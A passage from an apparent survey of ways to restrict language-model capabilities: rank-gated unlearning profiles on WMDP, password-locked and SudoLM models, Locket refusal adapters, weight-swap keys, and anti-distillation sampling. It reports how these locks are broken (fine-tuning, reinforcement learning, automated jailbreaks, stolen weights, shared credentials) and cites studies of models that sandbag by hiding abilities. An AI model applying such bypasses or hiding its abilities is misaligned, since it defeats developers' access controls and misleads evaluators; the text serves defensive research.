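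Other systems that treat users differently face the same problem. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encrypts groups of hidden units in a model that users run on their own machines, and gives each user the keys for their permitted tasks. Users can't combine their keys to unlock a task that none of them may use, but users who together have permission for every task can reconstruct the full model. Wang and colleagues treat this as a fault in the access policy, outside the scope of their defence. That seems fair, since encryption can't stop users from cooperating.

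### How much the profiles suppress

Vanagas and colleagues tested their method on two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers with three adjustable matrices each, which makes 84 coordinates. Ten levels at each coordinate give 10⁸⁴ possible profiles.

The fine-tuning alternated between lowering all coordinates to the same level and lowering one to three random coordinates to separate levels, because a useful profile would restrict only a few coordinates. To find such profiles, the researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of setting each coordinate to each level, measured the most promising cuts, and combined them step by step. The procedure took about 45 hours of GPU time for one model. Adding another user requires a new search but no new fine-tuning.

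The forget set was the WMDP questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The retain set came from seven MMLU subjects. Three were close to the hazardous subjects (college biology, chemistry and computer science), and the other four were philosophy, American history, international law and macroeconomics. The search also allowed a profile to raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 10 per cent.

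The researchers split each set of questions in half before measuring anything. They ran the search on only one half and used the other once, at the end. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell in each subject under the profile meant to suppress it. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Model | Subject | Questions used in the search | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 |
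| | Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| | Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Biology | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| | Chemistry | 7.4 | −4.1 |
| | Cybersecurity | 7.9 | 2.5 |

With so many possible profiles, a search will find some that fail by chance on the questions it uses. Much of the effect disappeared on new questions. The cybersecurity profile made Qwen3 slightly better at cybersecurity, and the chemistry profile made SmolLM2 better at chemistry. On SmolLM2, only the drop in biology was clearly distinguishable from zero.

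Even the successes are small. On the held-out biology questions, Qwen3 scored about 65 per cent at full access and 61 per cent with the profile that restricts biology, a difference a user would hardly notice. RMU and ELM had brought Zephyr, which started with a similar score, down to about 30 per cent.

The profiles also barely differ from one another. The next table gives the held-out losses on Qwen3 for each profile alone and for their meets.

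| Profile | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Hazardous cybersecurity | Related MMLU subjects | Unrelated MMLU subjects | Rise in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 12 |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 18 |
| Biology and cybersecurity | 5.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 22 |
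| Chemistry and cybersecurity | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 27 |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 37 |

All three single profiles lowered scores on hazardous biology by almost the same amount, and the biology profile lowered chemistry scores more than biology scores. The held-out half contains only about 200 chemistry questions, so the profiles differ on chemistry by just one or two questions. If the biosecurity laboratory had the chemistry profile and a chemical company had the biology profile, the laboratory would lose about as much biology as the company, and the company would lose about as much chemistry as the laboratory.

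Another check casts doubt on how specifically the chemistry profile targets chemistry. When the researchers made the search start from the coordinates that seemed least specific to chemistry, it still found a profile that lowered the chemistry score by 7.4 points. The original chemistry profile had looked well targeted on the questions used in the search, where it lowered the chemistry score by 16.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the biology profile.

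Cybersecurity seemed the hardest subject to suppress. No cybersecurity profile on either model stayed within the perplexity limit, and the table shows the Qwen3 profile that exceeded it by the least. Part of the explanation is that Qwen3 answered only 43 per cent of the cybersecurity questions correctly before any cut, which left fewer correct answers to remove. When Vanagas and colleagues compared only questions that the model had answered correctly at full access, with 87 from each subject, cybersecurity responded about as much as biology did, while chemistry remained unusually easy to disrupt.

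### Why harmless restrictions can do damage together

A model gives the answer it scores highest, so its confidence in a right answer can fall a lot without changing the answer. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong one by a margin of 1.0. If two profiles each cut that margin by 0.6, either one alone leaves the right answer ahead by 0.4, and the test shows no damage. With both applied, the margin is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model gets the question wrong.

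If every question in the retain set were like this, neither restriction would lower the score on its own, but the two together would bring it to zero. Vanagas and colleagues use this example to prove that a developer can't use accuracy scores for each restriction alone to put a useful upper limit on the combined damage, so the only safe course is to test the restrictions together.

Combining profiles had a modest effect on Qwen3. Of the 92 related questions that the model answered correctly under the biology and chemistry profiles separately, it missed three when both were applied. Combining them harmed SmolLM2 much more. No single profile changed its score on the unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

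Combining separately chosen profiles also broke the perplexity limit in all 24 runs on Qwen3 and all four on SmolLM2. A single search for a profile that suppresses several subjects at once could stay within the limit, but the developer would then need a separate search for each combination of restrictions and would lose much of the convenience of reusing profiles. Combining also caused a milder problem in GRAM, whose performance on general text slipped when all four modules were on.

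### The assumption behind the security result

The researchers also prove that adding a second restriction can't undo the first. In symbols, for profiles c and c′ and a hazardous subject:

accuracy(meet of c and c′) ≤ the lower of accuracy(c) and accuracy(c′)

The proof assumes that lowering a level never raises the model's accuracy on the subject. The nested levels guarantee only that a lower profile has fewer calculations available. Sharma and colleagues had found with GPT-J that fewer calculations don't always mean worse answers. When Vanagas and colleagues tested the assumption by lowering one coordinate at a time, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by as much as 4.3 points.

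The proof needs the assumption to hold only between a meet and the profiles that make it up. The held-out results mostly support this narrower assumption. In 35 of 180 comparisons, a combination suppressed a subject less than the single profile for that subject had, but never by more than 2.4 points, and none of these reversals was statistically significant. On average, combining profiles deepened the suppression by 1.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the subject. The search half had 102 such reversals, some as large as 11 points, apparently also because the profiles were chosen on the same questions.

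So a second restriction usually strengthens the first, and the theorem holds approximately. But these results are averages over fixed test questions. The researchers leave open what would happen if a user tried to get around a restriction by rewording a question until the model gave a better answer.

Vanagas and colleagues also checked whether the profiles mask knowledge, meaning that the model still works out the right answer internally but doesn't give it. With complete masking, the model's answers would get worse, but a classifier reading its activations would do as well as before. On held-out questions, the gap between the classifier's performance and the model's was at most 13 per cent of what complete masking would produce, and they conclude that the profiles remove the capability for that user. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the profiles had lowered the scores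 so little that there was hardly anything to mask, and the classifier could still read much of the hazardous knowledge at the last layer.

They had hoped to detect masking without looking inside the model. They expected masked knowledge to reappear when a second restriction disturbed whatever was hiding it, so the profiles with the most masking should lose the most suppression when combined. The correlation between masking and lost suppression was 0.88 on the search questions but −0.39 on the held-out questions, and they report the test as a failure. This is probably the paper's clearest warning against judging a restriction by the questions used to design it.

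### Users may only send queries

Both systems are designed for users who can send prompts and read answers but can't touch the weights or choose their own levels. Someone who steals the weights gets every term of every matrix and can run the model at full rank. According to both papers, fine-tuning can also restore suppressed abilities. A developer who relies on rank gating therefore can't let restricted customers fine-tune the gated model, even through a service on the developer's own machines.

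Rank gating likewise depends on the developer controlling how the model runs, so it offers no protection once the weights are public, as El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. They want to release one set of weights to everybody and still reserve some capabilities for authorised users, so their restriction has to hold on a machine that the user controls.

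## Locking a capability behind a password or key

A lock leaves a capability in the model but makes it available only to certain people. The key can be a phrase in the prompt, a record in the developer's account system, or a list of instructions for rearranging the model's weights. The choice of key matters most once someone else has the weights. A thief can train the model to use the capability without a password, but that training doesn't reveal how to rearrange the weights.

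### A password in the prompt

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a developer testing a model for dangerous abilities could bring out an ability that the model hides. To test this, the researchers needed models with abilities they had hidden themselves; they were not trying to control access.

They fine-tuned a model on two kinds of examples. If the password appeared before and after the question, the example answer came from a strong model. If it didn't, the answer came from a much weaker one. For each question x, training lowers

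L(θ) = −log p(y_strong | password + x + password) − log p(y_weak | x)

where p is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to an answer, and y_strong and y_weak are the two models' answers. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write code like the much smaller Pythia-1B whenever the password was missing. A user might not notice such a lock, because the model still attempts the task and just does it badly.

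The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning the model on correct answers. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Giving each subject its own password gave little extra protection, because demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too. This is a problem for a developer who wants to give a biosecurity laboratory access only to virology and a reactor designer access only to nuclear physics.

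An attacker who can recognise a correct answer, but has none to show the model, can use reinforcement learning. This method recovered most of the coding ability. It worked poorly on maths because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which meant there was rarely a correct answer to reward. It recovered nothing from models that had learned to output random tokens when the password was missing.

Models locked from the start of training were somewhat harder to unlock than models locked by fine-tuning. On a toy task with lists of numbers, unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations, but the number was still small.

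Later experiments on larger models gave similar results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform in tests. They locked versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and found that one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on it. Demonstrations of tasks that weren't locked did not restore performance. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models without changing any weights.

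Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for their own reasons. This makes the results less useful to safety testers, but they apply directly to developers considering a password to control access.

### SudoLM: refusing without the key

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed the lock in *SudoLM* for access control. The key is a string of ten random tokens that an authorised user puts in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. Without the key, the model refuses questions on restricted subjects and answers everything else normally.

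They train the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one of which it should prefer. For a restricted question with the key, the full answer is the better one and a refusal is the worse one. Without the key, the order is reversed. The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ( β · log [p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β · log [p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, and p_ref is the model's probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. The overall objective is

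L_SUDO = L_priv + L_pub

where L_priv is this loss on restricted questions with the key in the prompt, and L_pub is the same loss on unrestricted questions.

Liu and colleagues first locked Llama 3 8B Instruct's ability to answer medical questions. With the key, the model scored 92.5 on medical questions, about the same as a model fine-tuned on the same data without a lock (91.8). Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 65.2 to 63.9 per cent. Without the key, it refused more than 99 per cent of medical questions.

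The lock leaked more in a second test with a finer restriction, which covered a random tenth of the invented authors in TOFU. The published accuracy figures imply that, of the 400 questions about these authors, Llama 2 7B answered about 69 without the key, Llama 3 about 43 and Llama 2 13B about 5. A model can recognise a medical question by its topic, but it can't tell from an author's name whether that author is restricted, so it has to memorise the list.

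Guessing a SudoLM key is impractical, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of ten tokens. None of the wrong keys that Liu and colleagues tried unlocked the model. Fine-tuning is the more serious threat, but they don't report testing a fine-tuning attack. El Feghali and colleagues argue that an attacker who has the weights can train a SudoLM model to answer without any key, as with password-locked models. They are very probably right, since SudoLM also trains the model to make its behavior depend on a few tokens of input.

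SudoLM has only one key and two levels of access. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a lock with separate keys for general use, coding and maths. The developer's service can supply the key for each request, so users never have to handle it.

### Locket: adapters that refuse

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *Locket*, had a commercial purpose. They imagine a chatbot company that sells features one at a time, so that one customer pays for maths and another for summarising documents. They set four requirements for a lock:

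1. The model refuses requests for locked features.
2. Unlocked features work as well as they would without the lock.
3. Users can't get around the lock with jailbreaks or with someone else's credential.
4. The lock still works with many features and many customers.

Locket trains one LoRA adapter for each feature, and each adapter makes the model refuse requests for its feature. When a customer logs in, the system looks up what they have paid for, adds together the adapters for everything else, and attaches the result to an unchanged base model. If the software fails to attach an adapter, the user gets a feature they haven't paid for. GRAM's removable modules each add a subject instead, so the user loses a subject if the software fails to switch on its module.

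The loss for each adapter has two parts:

L_lock = L_utility + L_robust

L_utility is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of predictions is from another. It keeps the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to those of the base model. L_robust trains the refusal:

L_robust = −log p(refusal | x, δ) − log(1 − p(answer | x, δ))

Here δ is a small change to the model's activations. In each step, training first searches for the δ that makes the model most likely to answer the locked question x, then adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses anyway. Jailbreaks also work by changing the model's activations, so this training should help against jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

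Adding several of these adapters together made their refusals reinforce each other until the model answered every prompt with a string of apologies. Locket therefore limits the combined adapter's spectral norm, which is the most the adapter can magnify any input. The limit at each layer is the largest norm of any single adapter, multiplied by a setting τ. For example, if two adapters have norms of 2.0 and 1.5 at some layer and τ is 0.8, the limit is 1.6. If the combined adapter has a norm of 3.2, Locket halves its weights at that layer.

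### How well Locket meets its requirements

He et al. tested Locket on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, locking up to four features: competition maths, database queries, summarising and general knowledge (MMLU). The score on every locked feature fell to zero, so Locket met the first requirement.

Most unlocked features stayed within three percentage points of their original scores. The worst result was on Llama 3, where locking general knowledge and database queries cut the maths score by a quarter, from 28 to 21 per cent. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the maths questions in MMLU, which trained the general-knowledge adapter to refuse some maths.

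For the third requirement, they compared Locket with a password lock they had trained to refuse. The strongest attack was AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that writes and improves jailbreaks automatically. It succeeded on 68 to 97 per cent of questions against the password lock and on 3 to 5 per cent against Locket. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as a success, so some successes may have been useless answers.

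Locket's results against jailbreaks are impressive, but its comparison understates how well passwords can work. The password lock had no training against jailbreaks and seems to have been poorly trained in general. On Llama 3, locking maths with a password cut the MMLU score from 67 to 6 per cent, whereas SudoLM locked medicine in the same model with a drop of about one point. Much of Locket's advantage probably comes from its adversarial training, which a developer could also use with a password.

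Whether a 5 per cent jailbreak success rate is low enough depends on the capability. A company selling maths help can tolerate it, because few customers would run a jailbreaking program to avoid a small fee. Someone who wants help with a pathogen has a stronger motive and may need only a few answers.

The fourth requirement is met less well when more than four features are locked. He and colleagues locked as many as eight on DeepSeek-7B-Math, using individual MMLU subjects as the extra features. With seven locked, the score on philosophy, the one subject still unlocked, fell from 49 to 34 per cent. The model still scored 10 per cent on law, which was supposed to be locked, compared with 35 per cent originally. If its answers were as accurate as before, it was answering more than a quarter of the law questions. In a separate test on Llama 3 70B, locking three features lowered the general-knowledge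 score from 81 to 75 per cent.

Locket's adapters only suppress a capability, even if the model refuses every time, because the base model underneath keeps every ability it had. Locket assumes that customers can send prompts but cannot access the weights. Someone who steals the weights can leave the adapters off. Łucki and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to undo most of the refusal training they tested on hazardous biology, so merging the adapters permanently into the weights would probably delay a thief only briefly.

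### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues designed tiered language models for published weights, with a list of swaps as the key. Each entry gives two attention heads, or two hidden units, in different layers, and the user exchanges their weights. The published file runs as an ordinary language model until the user applies the key, which changes the model's calculation by moving about 5 per cent of its weights without altering their values.

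A developer can't add this lock to a finished model. Random swaps affecting 5 per cent of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open model, lowered its MMLU score from 74.7 to 50.8 per cent. The model has to learn to work in both arrangements from the start of pretraining.

Let S be the weights that the key moves and R all the others. Joint pretraining runs the model on the same public text in both arrangements and updates the two groups of weights differently:

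update to S: from ∇L_key

update to R: from 0.5 · ∇L_public + 0.5 · ∇L_key

L_key is the ordinary prediction loss with the key applied, L_public is the loss without it, and ∇ is the gradient. The public arrangement has no influence over S, so it learns to rely on R. The developer can then change S later without harming the public model much.

Private fine-tuning adds the restricted ability. It freezes R and trains only S, with the key applied, on the private data:

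L = L_private + β · KL(public model before ‖ public model now)

The first term falls as the keyed model gets better at the private material. The second term, weighted by β = 0.1, rises if the public model's predictions on ordinary text drift from what they were after pretraining.

### What the key unlocked

The researchers trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights on English web text, then used three harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

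| Private ability | Weights in the model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, from 4 billion tokens of text | 650 million | Prediction improved steadily | No improvement |
| Details of 400 invented people | 180 million | All recalled | None recalled |
| Following instructions | 650 million | Won over 85 per cent of comparisons | Won about 15 per cent |

The model's English stayed about as good as before in both arrangements. In the test of following instructions, the keyed model's win rate started at about 50 per cent and rose as the public model's fell, so the judge, another language model, was probably comparing the two with each other. If so, the win rates show that the key made a large difference, but they don't measure how well the keyed model follows instructions.

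Running every pretraining step in both arrangements roughly doubles the computing power needed. The researchers found that, for the 180-million-weight model, applying the key in only one step out of 20 cut the extra computing to about 5 per cent and hardly affected how well the model later learned Spanish. The models in the table, however, were trained with the key applied at every step. A 180-million-weight model trained that way also needed about 6 per cent more steps than an ordinary one to reach the same quality on public text.

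The method also works with several levels of access. In one test, the first key unlocked German, adding a second key unlocked Turkish, and adding a third key unlocked Spanish. The model kept each ability when it was trained on the next.

The lock protects only what the private training adds, as with Huang and Singh's private experts. To lock virology, a developer would first have to filter it out of the pretraining data and then teach it to the model in the private training, so a tiered model doesn't replace filtering.

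### Attacks on the rearranged model

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks to recover the biographies of the 400 invented people. In one, the attacker had the weights and half of the biographies but no key, and fine-tuned the public model on that half. When tested on the other half, the fine-tuned model recalled none of the details, even after 100 passes through the fine-tuning data, and did no better than a model that had never seen any of the biographies.

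Passing this test is meaningful because the same kind of test exposed the surviving knowledge in Deeb and Roger's unlearned models. The biographies were effectively absent for someone without the key, though all of them remained available to someone with it.

But the test covers isolated facts, and knowing about one invented person doesn't help anyone guess another's salary. The researchers report no such attack on Spanish or on following instructions. Password locks were easiest to break on skills such as coding, where one example could restore the whole ability, so a tiered model most needs testing on skills. An attacker could also ignore the lock and train the public model on published virology papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models.

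In the next attack, the researchers applied random parts of the correct key. Recall stayed near zero until they applied more than 90 per cent of the key's swaps.

They also checked whether an attacker could find the key from the weights. After private fine-tuning, the hidden units that the key moves tend to have smaller weights than the others. A simple detector that was told how many units to look for was right about slightly more than half of the units it picked. Even with a perfect detector, an attacker would still have to work out which units swap with each other. The key for the smaller model contains 878 swaps, and there are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ ways to pair the hidden units involved.

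That number would matter only to an attacker who had to guess the whole key at once. Recall of exact facts is a crude signal, but the model's prediction loss might improve slightly with each correct swap, which would let an attacker find the key piece by piece. El Feghali and colleagues say they have not tried this kind of structured search. They offer no mathematical proof of security, and their largest model is tiny by commercial standards. Tiered models are the most promising of these locks for published weights, but the evidence so far is much too thin to justify releasing a dangerous ability behind one.

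### Queries, stolen weights and shared credentials

The locks differ most in what happens after someone gets hold of the weights or passes on a credential.

| Lock | User who can only send prompts | Thief who has the weights | Authorised user who shares the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password or key in the prompt | Can't guess a long key, but jailbreaks often work unless the developer trains against them | Opens it with a little fine-tuning | Anyone with the password gets in, and changing it means retraining the model |
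| Locket's adapters | Jailbreaks succeeded on at most 5 per cent of questions | Leaves the adapters off | Anyone with the login gets in until the developer closes the account |
| Tiered model's key | Can't rearrange the weights through a prompt | Failed in three small tests without the key | Anyone with the key can open every copy of that model, permanently |

Locket is the most practical of these methods for a model that stays on the developer's servers. It works on a finished model, its adapters take about a second to attach at the start of a session, and He and colleagues tested it against strong jailbreaks. A tiered model would protect better against theft, but only if the developer kept the key on a few closely guarded machines, as with a separately stored GRAM module.

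Locket moves the credential from the model to the customer's account. He et al. count it as secure against credential sharing because the model contains no password to extract or pass on. They also assume that the company can identify its customers, but customers can share a login. Locket is still an improvement, since the company can watch for an account in use from several places and close it without retraining anything.

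*Identity Lock* (2025) describes a second barrier in case the access key to a customised model leaks. The model responds only to prompts that begin with a particular wake word. This stops a stranger who finds the access key, but not someone who also got the wake word from the owner.

The main weakness of a key for published weights is that users can share it. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kilobytes. They present the small size of their keys as an advantage, and it does make them easier to distribute, but an authorised user could also email one to anyone. The developer could put a new lock on the next model, but couldn't change the lock on copies that people had already downloaded or see what they did with them.

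In April 2026, outsiders got into Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected companies because of its hacking ability. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a small group from a private online forum began using it the day Anthropic announced the limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor. A person familiar with the matter said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

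A lock inside the model would not have kept this group out if the contractor's credentials included the means to open it. Anthropic could at least withdraw the access because Mythos ran on servers it could control, which would not have been possible if the model had been published and its key had leaked.

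## Altering a model's outputs so that they cannot be used to copy it

People who distill a model, by training another model on its answers, use the same access as paying customers, so locking capabilities doesn't stop them. A developer can instead try to alter the model's answers so that they don't help train another model but are still useful to readers.

Altering a model's outputs to prevent copying can also harm customers, because a student model learns from the same text that a customer reads. Training raises the probability that the student gives to each token of a reply, so a correct solution written for a customer also makes the student better at writing correct solutions. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, calls this a dual-use dilemma, because distillation copies the link between questions and answers that gives the service its value. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation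 Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a researcher and a distiller who ask for the same proof, which the distiller wants as training data. Leaving out steps would harm both the researcher and the distiller.

However, a reader and a student model use a reply differently. A reader takes in the meaning and skips over an odd word. Training adjusts the student's weights in response to every token, so two sentences with the same meaning can change those weights in different ways. Some customers need only the final answer, while a student learns a lot from the steps that lead to it. A student also learns from thousands of replies combined, while a customer may read just one. An alteration could therefore hurt the student more than the reader, at least until the distiller finds a way to undo it.

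Most tests of this idea use maths problems, which are easy to mark. Two common sets are GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. The teacher writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers.

### Antidistillation sampling

A language model normally chooses each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) shifts those probabilities towards tokens that are bad to train on.

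The developer doesn't know which student the distiller will use, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. Let θ_P be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ_P) its loss on the task the developer wants to protect, such as maths. One small training step on a candidate token x would change the proxy's weights to

θ_P⁺ = θ_P + η · ∇ log p(x; θ_P)

where η is the step size. The harm from training on that token is

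Δ(x) = ℓ(θ_P⁺) − ℓ(θ_P)

If Δ is positive, training on x makes the proxy worse at maths. The teacher then chooses its next token with

probability of x ∝ exp( log p_T(x) / τ + λ · Δ(x) )

Here p_T is the teacher's own probability, the temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the weight given to harming the student. With λ = 0, this is ordinary sampling.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.60 and "thus" a probability of 0.30. If λ · Δ is −0.5 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus", their new weights are 0.60 × e^(−0.5), or 0.36, and 0.30 × e^(0.5), or 0.49. "Thus" was half as likely as "so" and is now more likely, but a reader would hardly notice the change.

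Calculating Δ directly would take a training step and a full maths test for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this by calculating the gradient of the maths loss, g = ∇ℓ(θ_P), once. They then make a second copy of the proxy with weights θ_P + εg, where ε is tiny, so that the copy is slightly worse at maths. The approximate harm is

Δ̂(x) = [ log p(x; θ_P + εg) − log p(x; θ_P) ] / ε

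If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token would harm the proxy. Both the proxy and the worse copy have to run every time the teacher generates a token.

On GSM8K, the method let the teacher keep about 70 per cent accuracy while its traces left the student less accurate than before distillation. Simply making the teacher's choices more random harmed the student as much only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

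But accuracy here counts only the final answer, not the rest of the text a customer would have to read. In the published examples, with the teacher at 82 per cent, a solution about saving for a wallet reads almost normally, except that it calls the saver "Stingy Betty". At about 71 per cent, a solution about selling paintings starts by repeating the word "fiber" and saying that the model's main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, then solves the problem correctly.

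### Training the alteration into the teacher

In October 2026, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, described a method that needs the proxy only during training. They freeze the teacher and add a small adapter, A, which corrects the scores (logits) that the teacher gives to possible next tokens:

z = z₀ + δ · A(h)

The original scores are z₀, and h is the teacher's final list of activations. The developer can set δ anywhere from 0 (no defence) to 1 (full strength) without retraining.

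To train the adapter, the researchers slightly change the proxy's weights to make it worse at predicting the teacher's replies. The adapter learns to move the teacher's scores towards those of this worsened proxy. Other loss terms keep the scores close to the teacher's original scores and to the predictions of one of its middle layers, which the researchers use as a guide to natural wording. All these comparisons use only the 50 most likely tokens, which discourages the adapter from inserting nonsense.

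Protecting the text and hindering the student often require opposite changes. If g_u is the gradient for keeping the text useful and g_a is the gradient for hindering the student, each training step uses

g_u + w · g_a, with w = max(0, κ − ⟨g_u, g_a⟩ / ‖g_a‖²)

The fraction measures how much the step for useful text already hinders the student. With κ = 0.5, as in the experiments, a fraction of 0.2 gives w = 0.3. A fraction of −0.4 means the aims conflict, and w rises to 0.9 so that the step for useful text doesn't cancel the defence.

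The table compares the adapters with antidistillation sampling on GSM8K. Results are averages over three runs. Accuracy is a percentage, and another language model rated fluency from 1 to 100. Before distillation, the student scored 43.5.

| Strength | Defence | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary sampling | 89.4 | 57.5 | 97.3 |
| Mild | Antidistillation sampling | 89.2 | 60.5 | 96.4 |
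| | Logit adapters | 89.4 | 56.1 | 97.5 |
| Moderate | Antidistillation sampling | 84.5 | 56.3 | 88.5 |
| | Logit adapters | 83.0 | 52.2 | 94.1 |
| Strong | Antidistillation sampling | 79.1 | 50.8 | 64.5 |
| | Logit adapters | 79.9 | 47.7 | 87.5 |
| Strongest | Antidistillation sampling | 66.3 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| | Logit adapters | 68.2 | 39.2 | 79.3 |

The adapters beat antidistillation sampling at every strength, and their text is much more fluent at the stronger settings. They add 22 per cent to the time the teacher takes to answer, whereas antidistillation sampling more than triples it.

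The comparison with ordinary sampling is less encouraging. At the mild setting, which leaves customers no worse off, the student loses only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. At the strong setting, the student and the teacher each lose about 10 points, and the student still does better than before distillation. On MATH and MMLU (general exam questions), the student's accuracy under the adapters was within half a point of its accuracy under antidistillation sampling when the teacher's accuracy was about the same.

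The adapters also protect against some students better than others. When the teacher scored about 79 per cent, a student based on Google's Gemma 2 scored 28.6 per cent under the adapters and 35.1 per cent under antidistillation sampling. A student based on Qwen2.5 scored higher under the adapters (71.8 per cent) than under antidistillation sampling (68.2 per cent).

### Making the alteration hard to notice

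A distiller who can recognise altered traces can discard them. Dao and colleagues tested a simple filter that removed the most suspicious fifth of the traces. In a single run with the teacher at 79 per cent, the filter raised the student's score under the adapters from 47.3 to 51.8, slightly above its score under antidistillation sampling (50.0). At the strongest setting, the filter recovered about 10 points.

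In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (April 2026), Hartman, Choraria and colleagues try to make the alteration less visible by deleting a few of the teacher's sentences and leaving the rest unchanged. They look for "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually strong influence on the reasoning that follows. To find them, they identify the attention heads that repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences, then score each sentence by how much attention it gets from those heads. They delete sentences that express doubt, make plans or check work before any others, and never delete the problem statement or the final answer.

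The hope is that a reader can follow a solution without sentences like "wait, I made a mistake", while a student model trained without such sentences won't learn when to stop and check. There is some evidence that students pick up these habits. On MATH, the overlap between the teacher's and the student's five most influential sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.41 after distillation, where 1 would mean that all five match.

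The more sentences Hartman and colleagues deleted, the less accurate the student became. The deletions can't lower the teacher's accuracy, because its final answers stay in place, but they do make the text worse for readers, as measured by a language model's ratings of coherence, fluency and completeness.

| Alteration | MATH: teacher accuracy (%) | MATH: rating | GSM8K: teacher accuracy (%) | GSM8K: rating |
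|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 4.62 | 88.9 | 4.89 |
| Up to 5 sentences deleted | 54.7 | 4.34 | 88.9 | 4.68 |
| Up to 10 sentences deleted | 54.7 | 4.05 | 88.9 | 3.12 |
| Up to 30 sentences deleted | 54.7 | 2.56 | 88.9 | 1.06 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.08 | 53.8 | 4.44 | 38.6 | 3.04 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.18 | 40.2 | 2.97 | 11.4 | 1.35 |

A trace is still readable after five sentences are deleted, but deleting up to 30 from a short GSM8K solution leaves almost nothing. The teacher still counts as 88.9 per cent accurate in that case, although the score does not reflect the loss to a customer who wanted an explanation.

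The deletions also aren't always harder to detect than antidistillation sampling. On MATH, removing five sentences kept the traces much closer to the originals in wording and meaning than the milder setting of antidistillation sampling did, but it raised their perplexity by 24 per cent, compared with 2 per cent.

The comparison may also be unfair to antidistillation sampling. Hartman and colleagues got a teacher accuracy of 38.6 per cent on GSM8K with λ = 0.08. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, used the same teacher and proxy on GSM8K and kept the teacher's accuracy at 70 per cent or more with λ as high as 0.107. The two groups may have extracted the final answers differently.

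### DistillGuard's nine defences

In March 2026, Jiang tested simpler defences, which edit the teacher's reply after it is complete. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which trained on replies to 10,000 prompts about maths, programming and general tasks. The defences belong to three families:

- Perturbation has another model paraphrase the reply, with light, medium or heavy rewording.
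- Poisoning replaces 5, 15 or 30 per cent of replies with plausible wrong ones.
- Throttling removes the reasoning or cuts the reply off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

Jiang measures what the distiller keeps and what customers lose:

distillation effectiveness = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

distillation cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

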